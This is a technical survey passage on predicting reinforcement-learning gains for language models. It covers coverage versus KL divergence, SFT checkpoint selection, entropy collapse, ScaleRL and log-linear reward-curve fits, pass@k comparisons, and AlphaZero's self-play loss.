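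Actual coverage can be much better than this. Chen and colleagues trained small transformers to find paths through graphs with 8, 16 or 24 layers between start and target. Final KL divergence grew in proportion to path length, but coverage hardly changed. Both results came from the 5% of graphs that were too hard to learn from the available data. In these graphs, half the layers had a fork, and a complicated rule determined which way the source went. A model that guesses at each fork gives the right path a probability of 1/16 with 8 layers and 1/4,096 with 24. Its log-ratio on these graphs triples, but they remain 5% of the data, so they can never add more than five percentage points to $\text{Cov}_N$.

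### Why next-token training still tends to help

Although loss is a poor guide to coverage, pretraining still produces models that respond to RL, and Chen and colleagues' main theorem explains why. Suppose a model gives 5% of the training responses at least 1,000 times less probability than the source does. Each of these responses adds at least $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ nats to the model's loss relative to the source's, which comes to about 0.35 nats when averaged over all responses. The model could make up the difference by giving other training responses more probability than the source does, but it has less room to do this as the dataset grows. With enough data, a model that gives so many responses too little probability can't be the one with the lowest training loss.

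The argument holds even when the loss is not close to its floor. Suppose the source gives a certain response once in 1,000 times, and the training set has 500 examples. The response has a 61% chance of never appearing in the training set. If it never appears, the model with the lowest training loss gives it zero probability, which makes the KL divergence infinite even though the model misses only 0.1% of what the source produces. The guarantee improves with more data and doesn't explicitly depend on the length of the response.

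The theorem assumes that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the source exactly and that training finds the setting with the lowest training loss, but real training doesn't guarantee either. In a simplified model, Chen and colleagues show that ordinary gradient descent can make coverage depend on length again, and that limiting the size of each update removes this dependence. They suspect that Adam, a widely used optimizer, has a similar benefit, but they haven't proved it.

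### A case where lower loss meant worse coverage

In another graph experiment, the assumption that the model can match its source did not hold. Each graph had eight intermediate layers, and two of them had a fork between an even-numbered and an odd-numbered node. In 90% of the graphs, the source chose the even node in even layers and the odd node in odd layers. In the other 10%, it did the opposite. Which rule applied depended on a calculation using half of the graph's nodes, which was too hard for the model to learn during fine-tuning.

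KL divergence fell throughout fine-tuning, but coverage improved at first and then got worse. The best checkpoint for repeated sampling came in the middle, when the model handled both kinds of graph about equally well, rather than at the end, when KL divergence was lowest. Coverage predicted success about as well as KL divergence when the model had few attempts, and better when it had many.

A simplified calculation shows what happened. If the model can't tell the two kinds apart, it has to give some probability $q$ to the common rule and $1-q$ to the rare one. Its KL divergence is

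$$-0.9\ln q - 0.1\ln(1-q)$$

The loss is 0.69 nats for an even split and reaches its minimum of 0.33 at $q = 0.9$. Ten attempts solve 99.9% of all graphs with the even split but only 96.5% with the 90/10 split, because the model then finds the right path on 65% of the rare graphs. Training to reduce loss pushes the model towards the 90/10 split, which matches how often each path is right but makes search less effective.

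This needn't conflict with the chess law, in which lower pretraining loss was associated with better results after RL. The chess models differed in size and amount of data, and those with lower loss probably predicted most kinds of position better. A model can lower its loss but also lose coverage when it improves on common cases at the expense of rare ones.

### Estimating coverage

Nobody can calculate coverage ($\text{Cov}_N$) or KL divergence for natural text, because both depend on the source's true probabilities. Ranking models by loss on the same text also ranks them by KL divergence, but there is no similar way to rank them by coverage.

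Chen and colleagues propose a tournament between checkpoints instead. The developer compares each checkpoint with every rival, counting the held-out examples to which the rival gives at least $N$ times as much probability. The checkpoint whose highest count is lowest wins. In the graph experiment, this method picked better checkpoints than KL divergence did. The measurement problem doesn't arise in distillation, because the source is a teacher model whose probabilities the developer can read.

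### High scores after supervised fine-tuning

Developers often choose the SFT checkpoint with the highest score as the starting point for RL. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, 2025) tested this practice on hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU hours. They varied the SFT stage, ran GRPO on mathematics problems, and measured average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

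Training for more epochs (passes through the data) kept raising the score after SFT. For a Mistral model, that score rose for up to four epochs, but the score after RL stopped improving after two. Training on the shortest solutions also raised the SFT score faster than training on a random selection, but led to a lower score after RL. Short solutions are closer to what the model already writes, so it learns them easily but gains less from them. In some cases, RL on a model with a better SFT score gave a substantially worse result than RL on the base model without SFT.

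Kang and colleagues then looked for better predictors. These are the rank correlations between the results each measure predicted and the actual results after RL:

| What varied in SFT | Model | Pass@1 after SFT | Held-out loss | Pass@64 after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and epochs | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and epochs | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
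| Choice of examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | n/a | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | n/a | 0.98 |

One of the two better predictors is held-out loss, the model's next-token loss on worked solutions from the SFT dataset that it didn't train on. With more epochs, accuracy improved but held-out loss eventually rose sharply, and the models with high held-out loss gained less from RL. Lower held-out loss was therefore still a good sign, while the test score was misleading. Coverage may explain this, since a model that has memorized its training solutions may give very little probability to other good solutions, and a few of these are enough to raise an average of log-ratios.

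Held-out loss is useful for comparing candidates only when they share a dataset. When the team compared different selections of SFT examples, each selection had its own validation text, so the losses weren't comparable and pass@64 was the only usable measure.

The correlations also come from only two models. With a Qwen3 model, different SFT runs led to almost the same result after RL, and more epochs made that result worse, so Kang and colleagues left Qwen3 out of the statistical comparison. The table therefore shows how well the predictors work for models that benefit from SFT.

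### Low training loss and little variety

A model with lower loss on its training examples can gain less from RL. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained the 4-billion-parameter model from EvoLM on worked mathematics solutions for 2 or 32 epochs. Training loss was 0.111 nats per token after 2 epochs and 0.002 after 32. At 0.002, the model would reproduce a 500-token training solution word for word more than a third of the time. Between 2 and 32 epochs, pass@1 on MATH-500 rose slightly, from 15.2% to 15.8%, but the success rate over several attempts fell from 30.5% to 27.0%. The 32-epoch model then gained much less from RL than the 2-epoch model, both on mathematics and on unfamiliar tasks.

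The longer training had also reduced the model's entropy, its average uncertainty about its own next token, from 0.184 to 0.024. A model with very low entropy writes almost the same thing every time. Liu and colleagues recovered much of the lost gain from RL by averaging the overtrained model's parameters with those of the base model and resetting the neurons most responsible for its overconfidence.

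*Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter* (2026) reports that SFT on more varied solutions often gave lower accuracy before RL than the best alternative, but that models with more varied reasoning tended to be more accurate afterwards. Learning several methods spreads a model's probability among them, which can make its most likely answer less accurate but gives RL more methods to reinforce. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) cites Kang and colleagues' results, among others, as evidence that diversity predicts performance after RL better than accuracy does.

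### When the ranking reverses

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026) reports a case in which the usual rule picks the worst checkpoint. Aphale and Liu trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems for between 1 and 5.8 epochs, then ran the same 400 steps of GRPO from each of five checkpoints. They repeated everything with three random seeds, for a total of 15 runs.

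| SFT epochs | Entropy before RL (nats) | Pass@1 before RL | Peak pass@10 during RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% |

Peak pass@10 during RL had a rank correlation of −0.75 with pass@1 before RL and +0.69 with entropy. Pass@64 before RL, the measure that worked so well for Kang and colleagues, was between 89.7% and 93.2% for all five checkpoints, so it was barely useful for distinguishing the checkpoints.

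Aphale and Liu's explanation starts from the fact that GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of such a group of $g$ attempts is

$$(1-p)^g + p^g$$

With eight attempts per group, half of the groups carry no signal when $p$ falls to 8.3%. The checkpoint with 5.8 epochs started at 18.7%, where about 19% of groups carry no signal. In one seed, its pass@1 fell to 8.5% after 50 steps of RL and 2.0% after 200, by which point at least 85% of groups carried none. The share would be 85% if all problems were equally hard, and it rises if their difficulty varies. Aphale and Liu argue that low entropy starts the decline by making the model's attempts nearly identical, so that whole groups fail together, the training signal disappears, and the model can't recover.

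Results from the same procedure on DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B support part of this account. Its checkpoints began with pass@1 between 35% and 41%, far above the threshold, and all improved slightly under RL with no reversal. The most heavily trained checkpoint had an entropy of 0.185, lower than the best Qwen checkpoint's, so low entropy isn't harmful if the model succeeds often enough.

But most groups were still informative when the Qwen model began to decline, so a missing signal better explains why the model didn't recover than why it declined. Liu and colleagues also found larger, not smaller, gradients during RL in their overtrained model. Raising entropy artificially didn't help either. Aphale and Liu retrained the 5.8-epoch checkpoint with label smoothing, which shifts a little target probability from the correct token to every other token in the vocabulary. Pass@1 before RL rose to 60%,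 the highest in the study, but peak pass@10 during RL was only 21.4%. This is a single run, but its result fits neither the entropy account nor the threshold. Aphale and Liu suggest that the extra entropy went to tokens unrelated to correct solutions.

The reversal is also milder in a more thorough test with 128 attempts per problem. After RL, pass@10 was 59.7% for the checkpoint with one epoch of SFT, 64.3% for the one with 1.9 epochs, and 55.3% for the one with 5.8. All five checkpoints scored lower than they had before RL, so this recipe suited the model badly whatever the amount of SFT. The −0.75 is good evidence that choosing a checkpoint by pass@1 can backfire, but weak evidence for a general rule.

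### Losing coverage during training

A good starting point may not be enough, because the model's coverage changes during RL. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies REINFORCE, the basic method that GRPO builds on. It constructs a problem on which the base model needs no more than six attempts, on average, to produce the best answer. During training, the average reward rises steadily while the best answer becomes exponentially unlikely, and recovering it takes exponentially many steps. This happens even with exact gradients, which have no sampling noise.

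A model with lower loss can gain less from reinforcement learning because each update favors answers that are already common. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1/6, a decent answer has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 0.7, and the remaining answers have a reward of 0. The average reward is about 0.80. The model computes each answer's probability from a score, and REINFORCE changes that score in proportion to the answer's current probability times the difference between its reward and the average. This product is about 0.034 for the best answer and 0.072 for the decent one. Because the probabilities must add up to one, the larger increase in the decent answer's score makes the best answer slightly less likely after the first step, even though the average reward goes up.

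This example only works with partial rewards. With a single problem and a reward of either 0 or 1, the average reward is the probability of a correct answer, so one can't rise while the other falls. But real models share parameters across many problems, so improving on some could still make them worse at others.

A KL penalty for moving away from the base model doesn't prevent the collapse, because a penalty weak enough to let the model reach a high reward is too weak to protect the best answer in time. Huang and colleagues show that a stronger penalty works if the developer regularly replaces the base model in the penalty with the latest version of the model being trained. For a simplified class of models, the amount of sampling and training required then depends on the base model's coverage.

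### Skills without complete solutions

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested the need for coverage directly by rewarding models for producing a particular film quotation, with no partial credit. Qwen2-7B began with about a 3.5% probability of producing the quotation, made no progress for 40 steps, and then learned it. Qwen3-1.7B began at about 0.5% and never learned it. Models first trained to avoid the quotation also failed, while those first trained to produce it more often learned quickly.

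The limit depends on the reward. Clay and colleagues found that models could learn behavior they almost never produced if they received accurate partial credit, such as a score for how closely their text resembled the quotation. Partial credit is easy to define for a quotation, but for mathematics the team built it by hand for a single competition problem, and doing so for thousands would be much harder.

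Solving a hard problem usually requires combining several skills, and a model can have all of them without ever combining them successfully. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) therefore proposes measuring a base model in two ways. Full-solution support is how readily the model produces a complete correct solution within a feasible number of attempts. Primitive coverage is how reliably it performs each component skill when told exactly what to do. If both are high, RL can amplify what the model already does. If only primitive coverage is high, the model needs help combining its skills. If both are low, it needs to learn the skills first.

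Qu tested this on strings of five digits with two operations. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any tens. Applied in that order, they turn 12345 into 23451 and then 53451. Each test problem required two to four operations and used both kinds. Qu first taught three small models each operation separately, then gave some of them 100 or 300 examples that mixed the two, and finally ran the same GRPO training on all of them. The table shows pass@1 on held-out problems before and after RL:

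| Mixed examples before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% |
| 100 | 6.4% → 45.2% | 4.6% → 31.1% | 54.8% → 97.9% |
| 300 | 75.1% → 98.8% | 19.2% → 86.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% |

Without mixed examples, all three models performed the individual operations almost perfectly but solved none of the 150 held-out problems in 64 attempts each. The two Qwen models then gained nothing from RL, because they never produced a complete solution for it to reward. A hundred mixed examples were enough to make RL work. Qu doesn't report losses, but the loss on single operations would presumably have been very low even without the mixed examples.

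Before RL, Gemma had the same results as the Qwen models, with perfect component skills and no test problems solved, yet it improved a great deal. Qu found from the training logs that this was because Gemma, given 64 attempts at each of the 2,000 training problems, had solved 6 of them at least once. That could mean as few as six successes in 128,000 attempts. Model B succeeds about as rarely on the problems it misses, but Gemma's problems all depend on the same skill, so what it learned from a few successes carried over to the rest.

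The evidence for primitive coverage as a separate predictor is weaker. Qu also trained models on only the first operation and then gave them 300 mixed examples. They still failed almost every test of the second operation on its own but solved 0.1% to 0.5% of the complete problems, and RL raised that rate to between 17% and 40%. Qu acknowledges that primitive coverage hasn't yet been shown to predict anything that full-solution support doesn't. Gemma's result also means a pass@64 of zero on a benchmark doesn't rule out gains from RL, so developers who want to predict those gains should sample the model on the problems that RL will use.

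## Can reward curves replace loss for predicting reinforcement learning?

Loss and pass@k before RL help a developer choose a starting model, but they can't predict how well a particular RL recipe will work. Once a run has started, the developer can plot the success rate against the compute used and extend the curve. These reward curves are RL's closest equivalent to the scaling laws for loss. They forecast the later part of a stable run well, though mostly after the curve has begun to flatten. The usual curve also tracks only pass@1, which can rise while the model loses the ability to solve some problems.

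### The ScaleRL curve

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on RL experiments, mostly training an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. (A GPU-hour is one hour's work by one AI chip.) They held out 1,000 of about 53,000 problems, and every 100 training steps the model attempted each of these 16 times. The average success rate $R$ followed an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, against the logarithm of RL compute $C$:

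$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the success rate before RL. $A$ is the ceiling, the rate the model would approach with unlimited compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

Suppose a model starts at $R_0 = 0.2$ and has $A = 0.6$, $B = 1$ and $C_{\text{mid}} = 10{,}000$ GPU-hours. Its success rate is 0.40 at 10,000 GPU-hours, 0.52 at 40,000 and 0.56 at 90,000. The first 10,000 hours add 20 percentage points and the next 80,000 add 16. With $B = 2$ the model would learn more slowly at first, reaching 0.22 instead of 0.28 at 2,500 hours, but by 40,000 hours it would reach 0.58 instead of 0.52.

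Pretraining researchers usually fit a power law, which here would be $R = A - D/C^B$ with a constant $D$. The sigmoid approaches this formula when compute is far above $C_{\text{mid}}$. Khatri and colleagues preferred the sigmoid because the power law's estimate of the ceiling was unstable on their longest run. The estimate was 1.0 when they fitted the power law to results between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, and 0.74 when they fitted it to results from 5,000 hours onwards. The sigmoid's estimate was 0.645 both times, and the model leveled off at about 0.65.

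### How hard was the 100,000-hour test?

That run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half, leaving out the first 1,500 hours because early training is erratic. The results from the second half lay close to the extended curve. They used a recipe called ScaleRL, which combines existing methods that had worked well in their smaller experiments.

The prediction was easier than the number of GPU-hours suggests. The fitted values for this run ($A = 0.645$, $B = 1.70$, $C_{\text{mid}} = 10{,}909$) imply that the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 hours and 98% by 100,000. The curve therefore had to predict a further rise of at most three percentage points, and a forecast of no change would have been nearly as good. Two other tests, one on a larger model and one on shorter runs, also began when the model had made about 90% of its gain. The tests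 are good evidence that a stable run continues smoothly, but they provide little evidence about forecasting from an early stage.

They also extended the curve to only two or three times as much compute, whereas some of Kaplan and colleagues' trends for loss spanned more than seven orders of magnitude. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports accurate predictions over up to a hundredfold increase, but for agents playing two video games.

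Early data can't reveal the ceiling because very different curves start out the same. When $C$ is much smaller than $C_{\text{mid}}$, the formula is approximately

$$R(C) \approx R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{C_{\text{mid}}^B}\,C^B$$

so the data determine the fraction in front of $C^B$ but not $A$ and $C_{\text{mid}}$ separately. Compare the model above with one that has a ceiling of 1.0 and a $C_{\text{mid}}$ of 20,000. At 1,000 GPU-hours their success rates are 0.236 and 0.238, a difference smaller than the sampling noise in a test with 1,000 problems and 16 attempts at each. At 90,000 hours they are 0.56 and 0.85.

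### Every recipe has its own ceiling

A text's entropy sets the same minimum loss for every model, but the level at which a reward curve plateaus depends on the model, the training method, the answer length the developer allows and the difficulty of the held-out problems.

Even arithmetic precision can change the fitted ceiling. RL systems generate attempts with one piece of software and train on them with another, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. This mismatch distorts the probability ratios that GRPO and similar methods rely on. When Khatri and colleagues computed the model's last layer at higher precision, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 with the same model and problems. Removing this fix from the finished ScaleRL recipe made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, so the effect of one choice depends on the others.

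The table shows the fitted values for four runs. The last column, calculated from the formula, gives the share of its total gain that each model had made by 5,000 GPU-hours.

| Run | $C_{\text{mid}}$ (GPU-hours) | $B$ | $A$ | Share of gain at 5,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 | 79% |
| Longer answers (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 | 18% |
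| Larger batches (2,048 instead of 768) | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 | 21% |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 | 57% |

Three repeats of the standard run suggested an error of about 0.02 in $A$, so the differences in ceiling are probably real. A developer who compared the first three recipes at 5,000 hours would choose the standard one, which has the lowest ceiling. In conference slides, Khatri and colleagues warn that longer training can't make up for a recipe's low ceiling.

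The formula also can't describe a run that goes wrong, because the curve never falls. Khatri and colleagues' version of DeepSeek's GRPO recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more attempts were cut off at the length limit. They suggest watching the share of attempts cut off, since training usually broke down when that share reached 10% to 15%. Entropy was less useful because it was nearly identical throughout runs with small and large batches, even though the larger batches gave much better results on other tests.

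Finally, the curve measures the success rate on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. Scores on a separate mathematics competition rose along with it in the longest run, but in runs with small batches they stopped improving while the held-out success rate was still rising. Pretraining validation loss has the same limitation, though a pretraining corpus covers far more subjects than a set of competition problems.

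### The log-linear alternative

Many RL runs end before the curve flattens. For these, researchers often use a straight line against the logarithm of compute:

$$R(C) = R_0 + b\,\ln(C/C_{\text{ref}})$$

where $b$ is the slope and $C_{\text{ref}}$ is the compute at which the line passes through $R_0$. Shen and colleagues chose this form for their chess law because most of their runs covered only the early part of the sigmoid.

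Near its midpoint, a sigmoid is almost straight. In the worked example, the line that touches the curve at 10,000 GPU-hours has a slope of 0.1. Between 5,000 and 20,000 hours, the line and the curve differ by at most 0.3 percentage points. At 90,000 hours, the line gives 62% and the curve 56%. At a million hours, the line gives 86% and the curve 60%, and at about four million the line passes 100%. A good fit to existing results is therefore not enough to choose a formula for forecasting.

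In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two formulas on the same runs. They trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO, once on mathematics alone and once on mathematics with some programming. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 steps and continued training to step 350, for a total of nearly twice the compute used for the fit. On five benchmarks, each formula explained between about 85% and 99% of the variation over the first 200 steps.

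Both formulas extrapolated well in mathematics and less reliably in programming and planning. The straight line did better for the model trained only on mathematics. The other model began to level off, so the straight line increasingly overestimated it. At step 200 the two formulas fitted about equally well, so nobody could have known then which would predict each model better.

The fitted ceilings were much less reliable than the forecasts. For the model trained on both subjects, the ceiling on the programming test LiveCodeBench was 48.5% when Cheng and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours, and 38.0% when they measured the same run in training steps. The model had already scored 36.7% at step 200, so the room left for improvement was either 11.8 points or 1.3, depending on the fit. In another case the fitted ceiling was exactly 100%, the highest value they had allowed. Cheng and colleagues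 say these numbers don't establish long-run limits.

They also derive both formulas from a simplified model of RL in which training gradually makes a successful strategy more likely. The derivation supports each formula as an approximation over a limited range, with an error that shrinks with the square of the range's width. It does not support extrapolating either formula far beyond the data.

### Predicting a larger model from smaller ones

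Khatri and colleagues fit each model separately, while pretraining laws can forecast a model that nobody has trained yet. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tried to do the same for RL. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics and measured the failure rate $F$, which is one minus the success rate, on 500 held-out problems. They call this "test loss", but it has nothing to do with next-token loss. Their law is

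$$\ln F = E(N) - k(N)\ln C, \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $E(N)$ sets the model's overall level, and $k(N)$ is how fast it learns. If $k$ is 0.1, ten times the compute multiplies the failure rate by 0.79, for instance from 50% to 40%. Larger models have a higher $k$, but it approaches a limit $K_{\max}$, and the gains shrank noticeably above 32 billion parameters. With little compute, the 32-billion-parameter model outperformed the 72-billion-parameter model because each of its training steps used less compute.

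Tan and colleagues estimated the constants in $k(N)$ from models of up to 32 billion parameters, and the fitted formula closely predicted the learning speed of the 72-billion-parameter model. The same form fitted Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters, with different constants. The law describes how $k$ depends on model size but not how $E$ does, so it is better at predicting how quickly a larger model will improve than what level it will reach. In the chess experiment, pretraining loss predicted that level. Reward curves and loss may therefore predict best when used together, although no study has combined them for language models of this size.

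Tan's law has no ceiling below 100%, which seems to contradict ScaleRL, but the difference is smaller in practice. With $k = 0.1$, cutting the failure rate from 50% to 5% would take ten billion times the compute. Over the range either team could test, both formulas describe a success rate that rises more and more slowly. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) treats the two equations as ways to interpret results, not as universal laws. A better score may reflect a higher ceiling, faster learning, or a change in how the developer measured it.

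Tan's results also show that a reward curve for one subject can fail to reflect performance in others. RL on mathematics improved scores on other mathematics tests, but the mathematics curve did not show that scores in programming and science barely changed, or that larger models became worse at logic puzzles.

### What developers reported in 2026

Two large developers have published reward curves for their own models, and both describe the growth as log-linear. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that pass@1 and pass@16 on the training problems both rose log-linearly with the number of RL steps, and that accuracy on problems outside the training set also rose smoothly. Meta takes the rise in pass@16 as a sign that RL made the model more reliable without reducing the variety of its reasoning. But 16 attempts may be too few to detect a loss of variety. On two of Cheng's three mathematics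 tests, the RL model scored higher than the base model at 16 attempts but lower at 1,024.

Microsoft AI's much more detailed *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports log-linear improvement over thousands of RL steps in mathematics, programming and software repair. The model has about a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion for each token. The improvement in science and mathematics came from more than one run, however. Small numerical differences between the generating and training software, the same kind of mismatch that Khatri and colleagues found, sometimes built up until training collapsed. Going back to an earlier checkpoint often didn't help, because the damage had entered the parameters many steps before scores fell.

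Microsoft AI's fix was to collect about a million of the model's successful solutions, fine-tune a fresh pretrained model on them, and resume RL from there. The team used the same procedure to switch to better base models as they became available. It also raised the maximum answer length in stages from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. In ScaleRL's terms, several of these changes could have raised the ceiling. A long straight climb may therefore consist of several flattening curves, with the developers moving from each one to a higher one. If so, its slope partly reflects how often they found improvements, and extending the line assumes that they will keep finding them.

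Benchmark scores also have a ceiling. The finished model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, one of the benchmarks in Microsoft AI's plots, so that trend can't continue for long however much the model improves. Microsoft AI still used next-token loss on held-out text to choose the model's architecture and pretraining data, and used success rates only for RL.

### Does RL add abilities or concentrate existing ones?

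All of these curves except Meta's pass@16 show how often a single attempt succeeds. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that single-attempt success hides how RL changes the range of problems a model can solve. They compared base models with versions trained by RL on mathematics, programming or questions about images. The RL models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. In one run, pass@256 fell during training while pass@1 kept rising.

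To check whether the base model was just guessing answers over hundreds of attempts, Yue and colleagues read its solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution contained correct reasoning. The pattern was the same for programs, which are also hard to get right by guessing because they have to pass a set of tests. Perplexity measurements indicated that the RL models' solutions were already within the range of what the base models would write. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL had made existing reasoning easier to sample without adding anything fundamentally new. Distillation, by contrast, could extend the range of problems a model was able to solve.

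This fits the theory of coverage. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that standard RL can't learn from problems the model never solves, but argues that a curriculum can take a model past this limit. Yue and colleagues themselves suggested that longer training or interaction with an environment might also take a model past it. Khatri and colleagues mention the earlier ProRL project, in which 16,000 GPU-hours of RL on a small model produced solution strategies that the base model lacked. Yue's team tested models with much shorter training than developers now use, so their results don't set a limit on RL in general.

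Cheng and colleagues found changes in both directions within one model. The table compares Qwen3-14B before and after RL on mathematics:

| Test | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@1024 before | Pass@1024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7% | 25.8% | 63.1% | 63.7% |
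| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |

Pass@1 rose on every test. Pass@1024 fell on two of the three mathematics tests but rose sharply on BoxNet, where the model plans how to move colored boxes to their targets. Training Google's Gemma 3 12B with RL on the same problems lowered its pass@1 on BoxNet from 9.1% to 7.3% but raised its pass@1024 from 16% to 30%. So we can't predict from pass@1 whether pass@1024 will rise or fall.

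The AIME figures are weak evidence because each test has only 30 problems. The fall on AIME 2024 comes from two problems that the RL model never solved. The base model solved one of them three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once. Another set of samples could easily reverse the fall. The BoxNet result is stronger evidence, since the RL model was ahead at every number of attempts.

### How a choice of strategy can do both

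Cheng and colleagues explain these results by dividing each attempt into two steps. The model first picks a strategy, such as algebra or listing all the cases, and then carries it out. RL makes the strategies that succeed on the training problems more likely, and this preference carries over to similar problems. In an idealized version of their theory, training leaves only a favored set $S$ of strategies and preserves the base model's relative preferences within it:

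$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(z) = \frac{\pi_0(z)}{\pi_0(S)} \quad \text{for each strategy } z \text{ in } S$$

Here $\pi_0(z)$ is the base model's probability of choosing strategy $z$, and $\pi_0(S)$ is its total probability of choosing anything in $S$.

Suppose a base model tries algebra on 60% of its attempts at a problem, lists cases on 39.9%, and uses a symmetry argument on 0.1%. Only the symmetry argument works, so the model's pass@1024 is 64%. If training favors algebra and symmetry, the symmetry argument's share rises to 0.17% and pass@1024 rises to 82%. If training favors algebra and listing cases, the symmetry argument disappears and pass@1024 falls to zero. Pass@1 changes by no more than a tenth of a percentage point in either case, so neither change would be visible in a curve of average pass@1.

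Some losses are larger. In a second Qwen run, Cheng and colleagues added programming problems to the training data. Pass@1 on CodeContests rose from 19.7% to 31.6%, but pass@1024 fell from 63.1% to 60.5%, because the model gained 12 problems and lost 22. One of the lost problems was to sum the differences between all pairs in a long list of numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and one of its correct programs first sorted the list, which makes the sum quick to compute. All 1,024 of the RL model's attempts failed, and every program it wrote was too slow. Chance can't explain a fall from 37% to zero, yet the reward curve for this run would have looked like steady progress.

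To test whether RL changes a model's strategies, Cheng and colleagues had the base and RL models each attempt 240 problems 16 times, and used a language model to label the approach in each attempt. The average number of different approaches per problem fell from 3.24 before RL to 2.66 after. But 12.7% of the RL model's attempts used an approach that appeared in none of the base model's 16 attempts at that problem. On one programming problem, all the base model's attempts compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the RL model's attempts used a faster binary search.

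This doesn't prove that RL created those approaches, because an approach that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 attempts 44% of the time. The theory can't settle the question either, since it assumes a fixed list of strategies. It does show that pass@1024 can rise as much as BoxNet's did without new strategies. Finding out whether RL has added an ability would require sampling the base model far more heavily on the problems it seems unable to solve.

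## How is progress measured in games and when networks train against each other?

Reward curves track success on a fixed set of problems. In a two-player game, the difficulty depends on the opponent, and a system that learns by playing itself has an opponent that improves as fast as it does. Its win rate against itself therefore stays at 50% however strong it becomes. Its training loss is not much more informative, because the data used to compute it also keep changing. Researchers have mostly used ratings computed from matches instead. Over the ranges tested, these ratings rise with compute about as smoothly as next-token loss falls.

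### AlphaZero's moving targets

The chess models whose pretraining loss predicted their success after RL had learned from a fixed collection of human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which began with random moves and learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing itself, without any human games.

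For each position, AlphaZero's network gives a probability $p_a$ to every legal move $a$, and a forecast $v$ of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A tree search then uses the network to explore possible continuations. The number of times the search visits each move gives a second set of probabilities, $\pi_a$, which is usually better than the network's own. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

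$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \ln p_a + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $z$ is the actual result of the game. The first term is the squared error of the forecast. The second is a cross-entropy with the same form as next-token loss, except that the network predicts the search's choice of move instead of the next token. The last term only discourages large parameters.

Both targets change during training, because the latest network plays the games and guides the search. Suppose a position is winning but hard to play, and a win scores 1 and a loss −1. If weak players win from it 60% of the time, the best possible forecast is 0.2, and its average squared error is 0.96. If strong players win 95% of the time, the best forecast is 0.9 and the error falls to 0.19. The lowest achievable error falls because the players improved, whether or not the network forecasts any better.

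The second term can rise because of progress. Suppose the network and the search both give a certain move a probability of 5% and its only alternative 95%. The cross-entropy is 0.20 nats. The search then becomes strong enough to find that the first move is much better, and gives it 90%. The loss on this position rises to 2.70 nats because the network has not yet been trained to match the improved search.

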